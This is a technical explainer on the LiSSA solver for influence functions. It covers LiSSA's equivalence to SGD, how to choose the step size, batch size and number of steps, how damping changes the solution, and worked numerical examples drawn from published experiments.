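The recursion therefore converges to 1/η times the correct vector, as Zhu and Cangelosi state, and multiplying the result by η corrects this. In the example, omitting this step would give (1, 10, 100) instead of (0.1, 1, 10). The mistake is hard to notice because a common factor changes neither the ranking of training examples nor any correlation with retraining results. But it does invalidate comparisons of predicted and actual changes in loss, and of LiSSA's output with CG's.

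The effective damping also depends on whether η scales the damping term. In the pseudocode, η multiplies both the HVP and λw. If a program instead computes w ← g + (1 − d)w − η(HVP of w), its fixed point solves a system with damping d/η, so d = 0.01 and η = 0.001 give an effective damping of 10.

Software defaults vary widely. Darkon, a library that computes influence scores for TensorFlow models, defaults to a scale of 10,000, damping of 0.01, one repeat, batches of 10 and 10,000 steps, or 100,000 single-example products per query. curvlinops, a PyTorch library for curvature matrices, can approximate an inverse with a truncated Neumann series, using 100 terms and no scaling by default. Its documentation warns that the series can converge slowly or diverge until the numbers overflow, and recommends CG for better accuracy.

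### Why it is stochastic gradient descent

The recursion looks like a trick with power series, but it is the most familiar algorithm in machine learning applied to the quadratic q(u) from the first section, whose gradient is (H + λI)u − g. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the matrix with its value Aₜ on a random batch, where Aₜ now includes the damping, and takes a step of size η:

uₜ = uₜ₋₁ − η(Aₜuₜ₋₁ − g) = ηg + (I − ηAₜ)uₜ₋₁.

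LiSSA's inner loop is wₜ = g + (I − ηAₜ)wₜ₋₁. Multiply both sides by η and write u for ηw:

uₜ = ηg + (I − ηAₜ)uₜ₋₁.

The two updates are the same, so if both methods start from the same u and draw the same batches, they agree at every step. LiSSA starts at w = g, or u = ηg, which is where SGD arrives after one step from zero. T steps of LiSSA therefore give the same result as T + 1 steps of SGD started at zero.

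Fisher and colleagues give this proof for a form of LiSSA that multiplies g by η inside the loop and so needs no final rescaling. Agarwal and colleagues had made the same observation about their own algorithm. They called it a partial SGD because it samples the Hessian but uses the exact vector g, which they consider essential to their convergence guarantee.

Because LiSSA is equivalent to SGD on a quadratic, its scaling factor is a learning rate, and known results about SGD apply. For example, a run with constant η keeps fluctuating around the solution u* instead of settling on it. Even at u*, a batch gives the update η(g − Aₜu*), which is zero on average but rarely zero for any particular batch. Averaging the R repeats reduces these fluctuations.

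Fisher and colleagues also compare the number of single-example HVPs that the methods need. Let ε be the allowed squared error of the solution in the A-norm used for CG's error bound, Δ the squared length of the exact solution in that norm, and s² a measure of the sampling noise. Up to constants, the counts are

- CG: n√κ log(Δ/ε)
- SGD: s²/ε + κ log(κΔ/ε)

Only CG's count depends on the size of the training set, n, so SGD can reach a rough answer on a large dataset before CG completes one step. But the first term in SGD's count is proportional to 1/ε. Reducing the error tenfold means reducing ε a hundredfold, so that term becomes a hundred times larger, while CG needs only a fixed number of extra steps. These bounds assume a convex loss.

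### The example, step by step

Take H = diag(10, 1, 0.1) and g = (1, 1, 1) again, with no damping, η = 0.1 and the full H at every step, so that there is no noise. Starting from u = 0, each coordinate evolves separately:

uₜ = (1 − (1 − 0.1σ)ᵗ)/σ,

where σ is that coordinate's eigenvalue. The error shrinks by a factor of 0 per step in the first coordinate, 0.9 in the second and 0.99 in the third.

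| Steps | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 44 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 3.57 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 6.34 |
| 458 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 9.90 |
| Exact | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The first coordinate is correct after one step and the second is within 1% after 44, but the third needs about 458 steps. CG solved the same system exactly in three steps. With η set to one over the largest eigenvalue, each step multiplies the error in the slowest coordinate by 1 − 1/κ, so reaching 1% error takes about 4.6κ steps. Here, a budget of 100 terms, the default in curvlinops, would miss more than a third of the flat direction's contribution.

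The training examples with gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have true scores of 0.1 and 10. After ten steps, LiSSA gives 0.1 and 0.96. This order is correct, but the second score is less than a tenth of its true value. A third example with gradient (0, 2, 0) has a true score of 2, but LiSSA would give it 1.3 and rank it above the second example.

The error can also be large when the change between steps is small. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a common stopping rule that ends the recursion when successive iterates differ by less than a threshold, or after 10,000 steps. In the example, each step moves the third coordinate by only 1% of its remaining error. After about 230 steps, the movement has fallen to 0.01, but the coordinate is still off by 1, a tenth of the answer.

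Sampling adds noise on top of this slow convergence. Suppose the flat direction's curvature is 0.05 or 0.15 at random on each step, with the same η. Over a long run the third coordinate averages 10, the correct value, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 in a single run. Averaging ten runs reduces that to about 0.11. The two batches that threw CG off, whose steepest curvatures were 15 and 5, cause much less error here. If each step draws one of them at random, the first coordinate averages the correct 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. That is large relative to 0.1, but the error doesn't spread to the other coordinates as it did in CG, where a single step length mixed all three directions.

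### The test on handwritten digits

Koh and Liang tested the method on a ten-class logistic regression trained on MNIST, with n = 55,000 training images, p = 7,840 parameters and L2 regularisation of 0.01. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest influence scores. They compared the predicted change in test loss for each with the actual change after deleting the image and retraining. LiSSA used one image per step, with R = 10 and T = 5,000, and its predictions closely matched the actual changes.

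The whole estimate used fewer HVPs than one step of CG. If the draws were independent, about 40% of the training images were never sampled. Computing u took no more work than the next stage, which needs one gradient for each of the 55,000 images. A single run of 5,000 steps, a tenth of the work, gave noisier scores but still identified the most influential images.

Logistic regression is the easiest case for LiSSA, since the loss is convex and the regulariser keeps every eigenvalue of the Hessian above zero. Koh and Liang used CG to estimate influence for their convolutional network, so the agreement with retraining is not evidence about LiSSA. For neural networks, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reports that LiSSA usually needs thousands of steps.

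## Choosing the scaling factor, batch size and number of steps

LiSSA requires a choice of scaling factor η, batch size B and number of steps T. A bad choice can make the iterates diverge, which is easy to notice, or produce a stable, plausible vector that is far from the solution. People chose these settings by trial for years, until Klochkov and Liu showed how to derive all three from the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) and the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, of the Gauss-Newton matrix G.

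### The limit on η

Suppose first that every step uses the full matrix. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − η(σ + λ). The error shrinks if that factor lies between −1 and 1, so η(σ + λ) must stay below 2, and the steepest direction sets the limit. The usual condition is twice as strict:

η < 1/(λ_max + λ).

It keeps every factor between 0 and 1, so the error shrinks without changing sign. In the three-parameter example, H = diag(10, 1, 0.1) with no damping, the limits are 0.1 under the usual condition and 0.2 for convergence at all. Starting from u = 0, four choices of η give:

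| η | Factor, steepest direction | Factor, flattest direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 0.979 | Diverges; the first coordinate is off by about 1,400 after 100 steps |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 0.981 | Within 1% after about 240 steps |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | Within 1% after about 458 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.999 | Within 1% after about 4,600 steps |

If η is too large, the numbers soon overflow and the failure is obvious. A value that is too small is more dangerous because nothing in the run looks wrong. With η = 0.01 and 458 steps, for example, the third coordinate reaches only 3.7 instead of 10. Of the four values, 0.19 converges fastest, but it leaves almost no margin for sampling noise.

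### Tuning by trial

Koh and Liang left the scaling factor for networks to trial and error, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) leaves the number of repeats, number of steps and batch size to the user.

*FT-NCFM* (2025), a method for distilling the training data of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, runs LiSSA for 50 steps with batches of 32 and damping λ = 0.01. It uses 50 steps because more gave diminishing returns. Diminishing returns, like small changes between iterates, are weak evidence of convergence. If η is 1 or less, 50 steps recover at most 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of the solution in the flattest directions.

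Wang and colleagues tuned the plain solver more systematically. For each dataset they tried six values of η, from 1 down to 0.00001, and kept the one with the lowest average q over the last ten iterations. The best value was 1 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST, 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for a small regression dataset on concrete. The LDS was very sensitive to η. Using q to choose η is sensible because it needs no ground truth. The chosen η can also be reused for later queries on the same model, because the limit on η depends on the matrix and not on g. But the sweep takes six solves, and one can't tell from q whether a longer run would have done much better.

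Papers also differ on which matrix the limit on η applies to. Wang and colleagues apply it to the largest eigenvalue of the full matrix. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* and Zhu and Cangelosi apply it to the matrix of every sampled batch, whose largest eigenvalue may be much higher. The full-matrix limit is too weak to guarantee convergence with sampled batches.

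### An unbiased iteration that diverges

Suppose a model has one parameter, and LiSSA runs without damping on batches of one example. One training example in a hundred has curvature 100, and the rest have curvature 0. The average curvature is 1, so η = 1 is at the usual limit, and LiSSA would solve the system in one step if it used the full matrix instead of batches.

With sampling, a step multiplies the error by 1 when it draws a flat example and by 1 − 100 = −99 when it draws the curved one. The average factor is

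0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0,

so the expected error vanishes after one step. The average squared factor is

0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 99² = 99,

so the mean squared error grows 99-fold at every step.

A single run shows how both can be true. Let g = 1, so the solution is 1. Starting from 0, the iterate goes 1, 2, 3 and so on while the draws are flat. If the curved example is drawn when the iterate is 50, the next value is 50 − 5,000 + 1 = −4,949, and the next curved draw sends it to about half a million. A run of 1,000 steps includes around ten curved draws, enough for the iterate to reach a magnitude of about 10²⁰. The average over all possible runs is still exactly 1, because huge positive and negative values cancel. But averaging ten actual runs gives a value far from 1, so the repeats R don't fix the problem.

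Either a larger batch or a smaller η fixes this. The average curvature of a batch of B examples has variance 99/B, so at η = 1 the squared error is multiplied on average by 99/B per step, and it shrinks only if the batch exceeds 99. With one example per batch, the average factor is 1 − 2η + 100η², which is below 1 when η is below 0.02. The per-batch condition would set η to at most 0.01. At 0.01, every draw either leaves the error unchanged or removes it, which is safe but slow because the expected error falls by only 1% per step.

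Convergence proofs that treat the matrix as fixed do not account for this problem. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) derives a bound of (1 − d)ᴷ on the error remaining after K steps, where d is the damping in scaled units, by multiplying the error by the same matrix at every step. The bound is correct for full-batch products. With a fresh batch at each step, it applies only to the average of the iterates, and the average was not the source of the problem in the example above.

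### The condition on the squared error

Klochkov and Liu's theorem handles the average and the spread separately. If η < 1/(λ_max + λ), the average iterate converges:

‖E[uₜ] − u*‖ ≤ (1 − λη)ᵗ ‖u₀ − u*‖,

where u* is the solution and E averages over the random batches. For the spread, write Gₜ for the matrix on the batch at step t. One step multiplies the error by I − η(Gₜ + λI), and the average square of that matrix is

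(I − η(G + λI))² + η²(E[Gₜ²] − G²).

The first term is what the full matrix would give. The second is the variance of the batch matrix, which falls as the batch grows. In the one-parameter example the first term is 0 and the second is 99. If every eigenvalue of the sum is at most 1 − δ, for some δ between 0 and 1, then

E‖uₜ − u*‖² ≤ (1 − δ)ᵗ (2‖u₀ − u*‖² + ‖u*‖²) + η²Δ/δ,

where Δ is the average of ‖(G − Gₜ)u*‖², the squared error that a sampled product makes at the solution.

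Nobody can compute E[Gₜ²] for a large network, so Klochkov and Liu replace the variance with a simpler upper bound:

E[Gₜ²] − G² ⪯ (C/B) Tr(G) G.

The sign ⪯ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. C is a constant somewhat above 1, which they set to 2. For language models, B is the number of tokens, not sequences.

The trace appears because a single example can have much higher curvature than the full matrix. For a classifier, G is the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on a label drawn from the model's own predictions. The matrix ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ has one nonzero eigenvalue, ‖∇ℓ‖², whose average is Tr(G). One draw therefore has a curvature of around Tr(G) along its own gradient, while the full matrix has a curvature of at most λ_max in any direction. If the trace is 50 times λ_max, a step size that suits the full matrix is about 50 times too large for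 a single draw, and averaging the excess away takes on the order of 50 draws.

Under this condition the theorem becomes a rule. Set

η = 1/(λ_max + λ) and B ≥ C Tr(G)/λ_max.

Then, up to a constant,

E‖u_T − u*‖² ≲ (1 − λη)²ᵀ (‖u₀‖² + ‖u*‖²) + (η² Tr(G)/B) gᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g.

The first term is the convergence error. It shrinks with more steps and is small once T is several times 1/(ηλ). With this η, 1/(ηλ) is (λ_max + λ)/λ, which is approximately the condition number of the damped matrix if G has eigenvalues near zero. The second term is the sampling error. Using a larger batch or averaging several runs reduces it, but taking more steps doesn't change it.

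The required batch size does not depend on the damping λ, but the required number of steps is almost inversely proportional to it.

The published sampling term is probably too optimistic. The theorem divides the noise by δ because each step adds new noise before the old noise has died away, but the corollary drops that division. At these settings δ is about 2ηλ, so for λη = 0.015, which comes up below for ResNet-18, the missing factor is about 34. This worst case occurs only in the flattest directions, since old noise dies away within a few steps in steep ones. Still, the stated error bound describes the variance of one update, not of the final vector.

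Some problems do require a batch size of at least roughly Tr(G)/λ_max. Klochkov and Liu construct a logistic regression with coin-flip labels in which every input vector has the same squared length, Tr(H). With a batch below roughly Tr(H)/λ_max, the expected value of the iterate converges, but its mean squared error goes to infinity.

### Where the assumption may fail

The theorem holds for any matrix, including the exact Hessian, as long as the batch estimates are independent and unbiased. But Klochkov and Liu expect the bound on the variance to hold only for the Gauss-Newton matrix.

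The argument for the rule also assumes that each gradient is a uniformly random direction, stretched by G, times a random length r whose square averages 1. The constant C is then roughly the average of r⁴, so it is large if a few examples have very large gradients. The one-parameter example is an extreme case. Its trace and λ_max are both 1, so the rule with C = 2 gives a batch size of 2, but the squared error would still grow almost 50-fold per step. The correct constant in this example is 99. Data with rare outliers, such as mislabelled images that a model gets confidently wrong, could therefore need larger batches than the rule gives.

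A batch of text consists of whole sequences, and neighbouring tokens are not independent. The argument therefore requires the gradients of different tokens in a sequence to be nearly perpendicular, so that the absolute cosines between one token's gradient and all the others add up to a small number. Klochkov and Liu consider this reasonable because the gradients have so many dimensions. The assumption seems less safe for repetitive text, such as tables or boilerplate code, where many tokens may push the parameters the same way. In the worst case, a sequence of 500 such tokens would count as a single token.

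They checked the condition on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the language model OPT-1.3B by comparing the traces of the two sides at four batch sizes for each model. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the batch size, as the condition predicts. But the condition has to hold in every direction, and the trace only measures their sum. A single direction with too much variance could make a run diverge without changing the trace much.

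### Measuring the trace and the largest eigenvalue

Neither quantity requires forming the matrix. For the trace, draw a random vector v whose N entries, one per parameter, are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/N. The cross terms in vᵀGv average to zero, which leaves

E[vᵀGv] = Tr(G)/N.

Since vᵀGv is the average of (Jv)ᵀS(Jv) over examples, each evaluation needs only forward passes. Klochkov and Liu averaged 1,600 evaluations, each with its own vector and batch. The spread of these values gives a standard error for the average.

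They estimated λ_max by random sketching, which compresses G into a small matrix with similar leading eigenvalues. Let Φ be a d × N matrix of independent random entries with variance 1/d. Multiplying G by each row of Φ takes d HVPs, and multiplying the results by Φ gives the d × d matrix ΦGΦᵀ. Ordinary software can find its largest eigenvalue. Subtracting Tr(ΦGΦᵀ)/d from this eigenvalue corrects for the many small eigenvalues of G, whose total the compression spreads evenly over the eigenvalues of ΦGΦᵀ.

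Storing Φ would take as much memory as d copies of the model, so the program regenerates its entries from a fixed random seed when needed. Projecting onto 50 dimensions can still take as long as computing a gradient. To speed this up, the program projects each layer separately and concatenates the results instead of adding them. This gives a network with L layers L times as many dimensions for almost the same computation.

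The error in the estimated eigenvalue is at most a multiple of ‖G‖_F/√d, where ‖G‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues. Klochkov and Liu suggest d = 5,000, which makes ‖G‖_F/√d 3% to 6% of λ_max for the three language models. The published norms for the two vision models can't be right. The one for ResNet-18 is 25,500, but a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, a trace of about 15,000 and a largest eigenvalue of 270 has a norm of at most √(270 × 15,000), or about 2,000. With that ceiling as the norm, ‖G‖_F/√d for ResNet-18 is about 10% of λ_max. The error bound doesn't include the noise from estimating each HVP on a sample, as Klochkov and Liu acknowledge.

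Sketching with d = 5,000 and batches of 5,000 images takes 25 million single-image products, equivalent to about 20 passes over ImageNet, the 1.28 million labelled photographs used to train these vision models. That is about 1,700 times as many products as in the LiSSA run that the rule recommends for ResNet-18, though each model needs the estimate only once.

Power iteration is a simpler textbook method when only λ_max is needed. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by G, rescaling it to unit length each time, until the growth per multiplication settles at λ_max. In the three-parameter example, starting from (1, 1, 1), the second multiplication stretches the vector by a factor of 9.95, close to the true λ_max of 10. The estimate approaches λ_max from below, which makes the computed limit on η slightly too high, so η should be set a little under that limit.

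### The rule applied to five models

For ResNet-18, Klochkov and Liu measured an average eigenvalue of 0.00132, which over 11 million parameters gives a trace of about 15,000. Their estimate of λ_max is 270. With λ = 5, the rule gives

- η < 1/(270 + 5) ≈ 0.0036, which they round down to 0.003
- B ≥ 2 × 15,000/270 ≈ 110, which they round to 100
- T = 2/(λη) = 2/(5 × 0.003) ≈ 133, which they round up to 150.

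The full run uses 15,000 single-image products, a little over 1% of ImageNet. The same calculation gives settings for the other models. In the table, the trace is the published average eigenvalue times the parameter count. The last column is (1 − λη)ᵀ, the fraction of the solution still missing in the flattest directions.

| Model | Parameters | Trace | λ_max | η | B, published | B, from the formula | T | Missing |
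|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 15,000 | 270 | 0.003 | 100 | 110 | 150 | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 20,000 | 470 | 0.002 | 5 | 87 | 200 | 13% |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 12,000 | 780 | 0.001 | 30 | 31 | 500 | 8% |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 40,000 | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 570,000 | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 | 200 | 2,000 | 14% |

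The batch size for ResNet-50 looks like a misprint, since the formula gives 87, not 5. Mistral's η is slightly too large. The limit is 1/5,605, or about 0.000178, so 0.00017 would be safer.

The batch sizes for the language models are counted in tokens, and all are smaller than a typical sequence, so one sequence per step is enough for stability if the assumption about token gradients holds. These are minimum sizes, and a larger batch also reduces sampling error.

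Setting T = 2/(λη) is a compromise between accuracy and the number of steps. In directions where G has almost no curvature, the fraction of the solution still missing after T steps is about e⁻², or 13.5%, whatever the model. Where the curvature equals λ, the missing fraction is e⁻⁴, or under 2%. Reducing the error to 1% in the flattest directions takes 4.6/(λη) steps, about 300 for ResNet-18. In experiments by Wang and colleagues on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the LDS kept rising as the flat directions converged, long after the steep ones had settled, so the missing part can matter.

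The step counts in the table also depend heavily on λ, which Klochkov and Liu set to 5 for demonstration. At λ = 0.01, a common default, the same formula gives about 67,000 steps for ResNet-18 instead of 133.

The rule also allows small batches if η shrinks to compensate. Under the assumed variance bound, the squared error shrinks whenever

η < 2/(λ_max + λ + C Tr(G)/B).

For ResNet-18 with a batch of 10, the limit is 2/(275 + 3,000), or about 0.0006. That is a sixth of the full-matrix value, so the run needs about six times as many steps, but each step uses a tenth of the data. The main reason to prefer larger batches is that a GPU processes 100 images in parallel much faster than ten batches of 10 in sequence.

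One of their own experiments, which compared influence scores between sentences and their paraphrases, doesn't fit the table. It ran LiSSA on OPT with λ = 5, η = 0.003 and 1,000 steps. If λ_max is 780, each step multiplies the error in the steepest direction by 1 − 0.003 × (780 + 5), or about −1.36, and the run should overflow. Either the reported η is a misprint or the eigenvalue estimate is too high. Anyone using the published value should measure λ_max again first.

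### Tests on ImageNet models

Klochkov and Liu checked the settings against PBRF on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using 25 training images and 500 test images picked at random from ImageNet. For each training image, they ran LiSSA on its gradient and took the dot product of the result with the gradient of each test image. They then fine-tuned the model on the PBRF objective for the same image, using double precision because the weight ε was only 10⁻⁸, and compared the two sets of 500 scores.

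For some training images the scores matched closely. For others, both methods gave values too close to zero to compare, and for a third group both gave large values that disagreed. Klochkov and Liu suggest that in this last group the fine-tuning moved the model too far for the quadratic approximation to hold. This explanation is hard to reconcile with such a small ε, since the fine-tuning moves the parameters by only about 10⁻⁸ times u. LiSSA's finite-difference products evaluate the network at θ ± 0.01u, a million times further from θ. If u is large, those points are more likely than the fine-tuned parameters to fall outside the region where the approximation holds.

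The same explanation may apply to the one image for which LiSSA overflowed on ResNet-50. Klochkov and Liu attribute the overflow to the image's large gradient. With exact products, though, multiplying g by a constant multiplies every iterate by the same constant, so a large gradient alone should not make a convergent run diverge. A finite difference breaks that proportionality. A batch size of 5, if the run really used the printed value, could also have caused the overflow.

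Agreement in the first group is also less informative about T than it seems, because the fine-tuning used the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps as LiSSA. Close to the trained parameters, the gradient of the PBRF objective is (G + λI)Δ + ε∇L(z), where Δ is the change in the parameters so far. SGD on that objective therefore follows LiSSA's recursion, with Δ = −εu. If LiSSA stops 13% short in the flattest directions, so does the fine-tuning. The match shows that the matrix-vector products and the linearisation are accurate for those images, but testing convergence would need a much longer fine-tuning run.

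A second experiment tested the batch rule by running 1,000 steps on ResNet-18 with batches of 10, 100 and 200, and correlating the influence scores for the 500 test images at different steps. The batch-of-10 result was averaged over ten runs so that it used as much data as the batch of 100. The correlations approached 1 faster with batches of 100 and 200 than with the averaged batches of 10.

This supports the claim that batch size affects the speed of convergence as well as the final noise. It also suggests that the rule is conservative. A batch of 10 is a fifth of Tr(G)/λ_max even before applying the safety factor C, yet it was reported as slower, not divergent. One likely reason is that the bound treats each image as a single sampled gradient, while the actual product averages over all 1,000 labels. The measure is also limited, because a high correlation between steps shows only that the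 pattern of scores has stopped changing.

### What later work adds

Nobody seems to have tested the rules independently. Wang and colleagues cite Klochkov and Liu on the difficulty of tuning LiSSA, but chose η by sweeping over values. *FT-NCFM* chose its settings by observation.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the closest outside evidence, a practical comparison of LiSSA with CG in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*. They trained a small transformer on English text from the Penn Treebank and analysed about 1.6 million of its parameters. They scored 500 training examples for each of ten queries, using CG as the reference. After about 75 minutes per query, LiSSA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with CG's, while CG took about 15 minutes. For both solvers, accuracy improved only in proportion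 to the logarithm of the running time, and Bao and colleagues conclude that neither gives usable scores in a practical time.

That result is discouraging for LiSSA, but it doesn't show whether the rules work. With weak damping, LiSSA would improve slowly even with a well-chosen η, because the flat directions need so many steps. A correlation of 0.52 could equally come from a poor η or from batches that are too small. One could test the rules directly by measuring λ_max and the trace on a model this small, running LiSSA at the recommended settings, and comparing the result with a CG solve at the same damping.

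## What damping changes in the answer and in the cost

Raising the damping λ is the easiest way to shorten a LiSSA run, but it also changes the vector the run converges to. In the three-parameter example, with H = diag(10, 1, 0.1) and g = (1, 1, 1), setting λ = 0.1 halves both the number of steps and the largest entry of the solution.

### A weight for every direction

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ, damping changes the weight on g's component from 1/σ to

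1/(σ + λ).

If σ is 100 times λ, damping changes the weight by about 1%. If σ is a hundredth of λ or less, the weight is within 1% of 1/λ. So directions with curvature well below λ all get nearly the same weight in the solution.

Klochkov and Liu multiply the solution by λ, which leaves the ranking of training examples unchanged. Each weight becomes λ/(σ + λ), which lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 in directions of high curvature and close to 1 in directions of low curvature. They point out that this is the reverse of principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. When λ is far above the largest eigenvalue, every weight is close to 1. The solution before rescaling is then about g/λ, and the influence score is about the dot product of two gradients, divided by λ.

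In the table, η is 1/(10 + λ), and the last column counts the steps until the slowest coordinate is within 1% of the damped solution.

| λ | Solution u | Angle between u and g | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 1, 10) | 50° | 458 |
| 0.1 | (0.099, 0.91, 5) | 47° | 230 |
| 1 | (0.091, 0.5, 0.91) | 34° | 44 |
| 10 | (0.05, 0.091, 0.099) | 15° | 7 |
| 100 | (0.0091, 0.0099, 0.0100) | 2° | 2 |

At λ = 0.1, the third entry falls from 10 to 5 because the curvature in that direction is also 0.1, while the first entry hardly changes. Damping can also change the ranking of training examples. Without it, an example with gradient (0, 0, 1) scores 10 and one with gradient (0, 2, 0) scores 2. The two tie at λ = 0.8, and above that the second example ranks higher, as it does in a plain dot product.

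CG gains less from damping because its error bound depends on √κ, where κ is the condition number. Setting λ = 0.1 lowers κ from 100 to about 50, which reduces the number of steps that guarantees a hundredfold smaller error from 27 to 19.

An L2 penalty in the training loss adds the same λI to the matrix as damping does, but it also changes the trained model. Its Hessian therefore belongs in the influence formula and isn't an approximation. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) describes the effect of this penalty on a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 8s. With a weaker penalty, the parameters moved out of the region where a linear approximation of the network holds, and the influence estimates became unreliable. Damping is added after training, so it wouldn't move the parameters back.

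### Stopping early also damps

A LiSSA run that stops after T steps gives each direction the weight

(1 − (1 − η(σ + λ))ᵀ)/(σ + λ), where the superscript is the step count.

Wang and colleagues show that this is roughly 1/(σ + λ + 1/(ηT)), so stopping early acts like extra damping of 1/(ηT). They first replace the power with e⁻ˣ, where x = ηT(σ + λ), and then replace 1 − e⁻ˣ with x/(1 + x). The last two expressions agree when x is very small or very large. In between, for long runs, the true weight is up to 30% higher than the approximation.

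With η = 0.1, T = 100 and no explicit damping, the formula gives an implicit damping of 0.1 and a third coordinate of 5. The actual run reaches 6.3, which corresponds to a damping of about 0.06 in that direction. The approximation is accurate enough to show whether implicit or explicit damping dominates, but not to correct for the damping.

A published λ therefore doesn't determine the total damping without η and T. *FT-NCFM* uses λ = 0.01 and 50 steps. If its η is at most 1, stopping early adds at least 0.02 of damping, at least twice the stated λ. The best step size that Wang and colleagues found for plain LiSSA on CIFAR-10 was 0.01, with λ = 0.014. A run of 200 steps at those settings would add 0.5, about 36 times λ. This may be one reason the LDS was so sensitive to η in their experiments, because reducing η tenfold at a fixed number of steps increases the implicit damping tenfold.

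Stopping CG early is not equivalent to damping with some λ. After two steps of the hand-worked run, the second coordinate was 1.87, compared with 1 in the undamped solution. Positive damping can only make a coordinate smaller, so no λ produces that vector.

### The trade-off on ResNet-18

Klochkov and Liu's measurements for ResNet-18 give a mean eigenvalue of 0.00132 and a largest eigenvalue of about 270. Their step rule, T = 2/(λη), with η at its limit of 1/(270 + λ) and batches of 100 images, gives the following costs for one query:

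| λ | λ divided by the mean eigenvalue | Most directions that can have σ above λ | Steps | Passes over ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,800 | 3,000 | 110 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 76 | 150,000 | 5,400 | 0.4 |
| 0.00132 | 1 | 11 million (all) | 410,000 | 32 |
| 0.000132 | 0.1 | 11 million (all) | 4.1 million | 320 |

The four million steps in the last row are for the flattest directions, which converge slowest, and still leave them about 13% short of their converged values. A direction of average curvature converges 11 times faster, in about 370,000 steps. For OPT, damping of a tenth of the mean eigenvalue would require 1.7 billion steps.

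The third column follows from the trace. The eigenvalues sum to about 15,000 and none is negative, so at most 3,000 of them can exceed 5. At λ = 5, more than 99.9% of the directions therefore keep at least half of the maximum weight, while the steepest keeps 1.8%. The score is a gradient dot product with at most 3,000 directions reduced by more than half.

The few steep directions of G can dominate a plain dot product of gradients. G is an average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ, so its steep directions are those in which many gradients have large components.

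Reaching the solution for a small λ takes more than a conventional number of steps, because stopping early adds damping of its own. With λ = 0.000132 and η = 1/270, stopping after 5,000 steps adds an implicit damping of 0.054, about 400 times λ. The result is close to what λ = 0.05 would give, and reducing λ further would hardly change it.

### Rules for choosing λ

Klochkov and Liu give no rule for choosing λ, and they used λ = 5 only for demonstration, but they conclude that LiSSA can be feasible on large models if the damping is large enough. They treat PBRF as the correct answer, and its objective contains λ, so the correct answer changes with λ. Raising λ also makes it easier for influence estimates to agree with PBRF, because the parameters move less and the linear approximation is more accurate. Comparing against PBRF can reveal a bad solver, but it can't show that one λ is better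 than another.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* also uses PBRF, but sets λ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, separately for each layer. Such a small λ is practical there because EK-FAC computes approximate eigenvalues σ explicitly and divides by σ + λ, which takes the same amount of computation for any λ. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) applies a similar rule to every method it compares, including LiSSA, but uses the layer's mean squared gradient entry instead of its mean eigenvalue. This setting is much harder for an iterative solver, because the implicit damping is likely to be much larger than λ unless the run is extremely long.

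Wang and colleagues derive λ from the training run. Suppose gradient descent trains a model for K steps with step size η′, and one example has a little extra weight ε. Each step then pushes the parameters by an extra −η′ε∇L(z), and every later step multiplies that push by I − η′G. If G and the gradient stay roughly constant, the total shift after K steps is

−εη′ Σₖ (I − η′G)ᵏ ∇L(z), with k running from 0 to K − 1.

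An example's effect on the finished model is LiSSA's series cut off after K terms, and the cutoff acts like damping of about 1/(η′K). On this account, λ reflects the training run as well as helping the solver numerically, so λ = 0 would be the wrong choice for a model trained for a finite time.

Wang and colleagues split training into three segments, compute 1/(η′K) for each and average the results. Their MNIST run had 1,920 steps with a step size of 0.03 and momentum of 0.9, so the effective step size η′ is about 0.3. A segment of K = 640 steps gives 1/(0.3 × 640) = 0.0052, the value they report. Across their datasets, λ ranges from 0.00091 to 0.10.

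For plain LiSSA, putting the rule λ = 1/(η′K) into T = 2/(λη) gives T = 2K × η′/η. If the solver's step size η equals the effective training step size η′, one query takes twice as many steps as the segment of training that λ came from.

LDS scores attributions against a reference that doesn't depend on λ, so it can be used to compare different values of λ. To measure how much the choice matters, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, varied the settings of several attribution methods on an MNIST network, a ResNet-9 and GPT-2, and scored each setting against 50 retrained models. In one experiment with CG, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. As λ increased, LDS often rose to a single peak and then fell, and the best settings differed between datasets and models.

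The gain with CG may come from a larger λ describing retraining better, or only from CG getting closer to its solution in the iterations available. If the matrix is the exact Hessian, damping may also make some negative eigenvalues positive. Separating these effects would require running CG to convergence at every λ.

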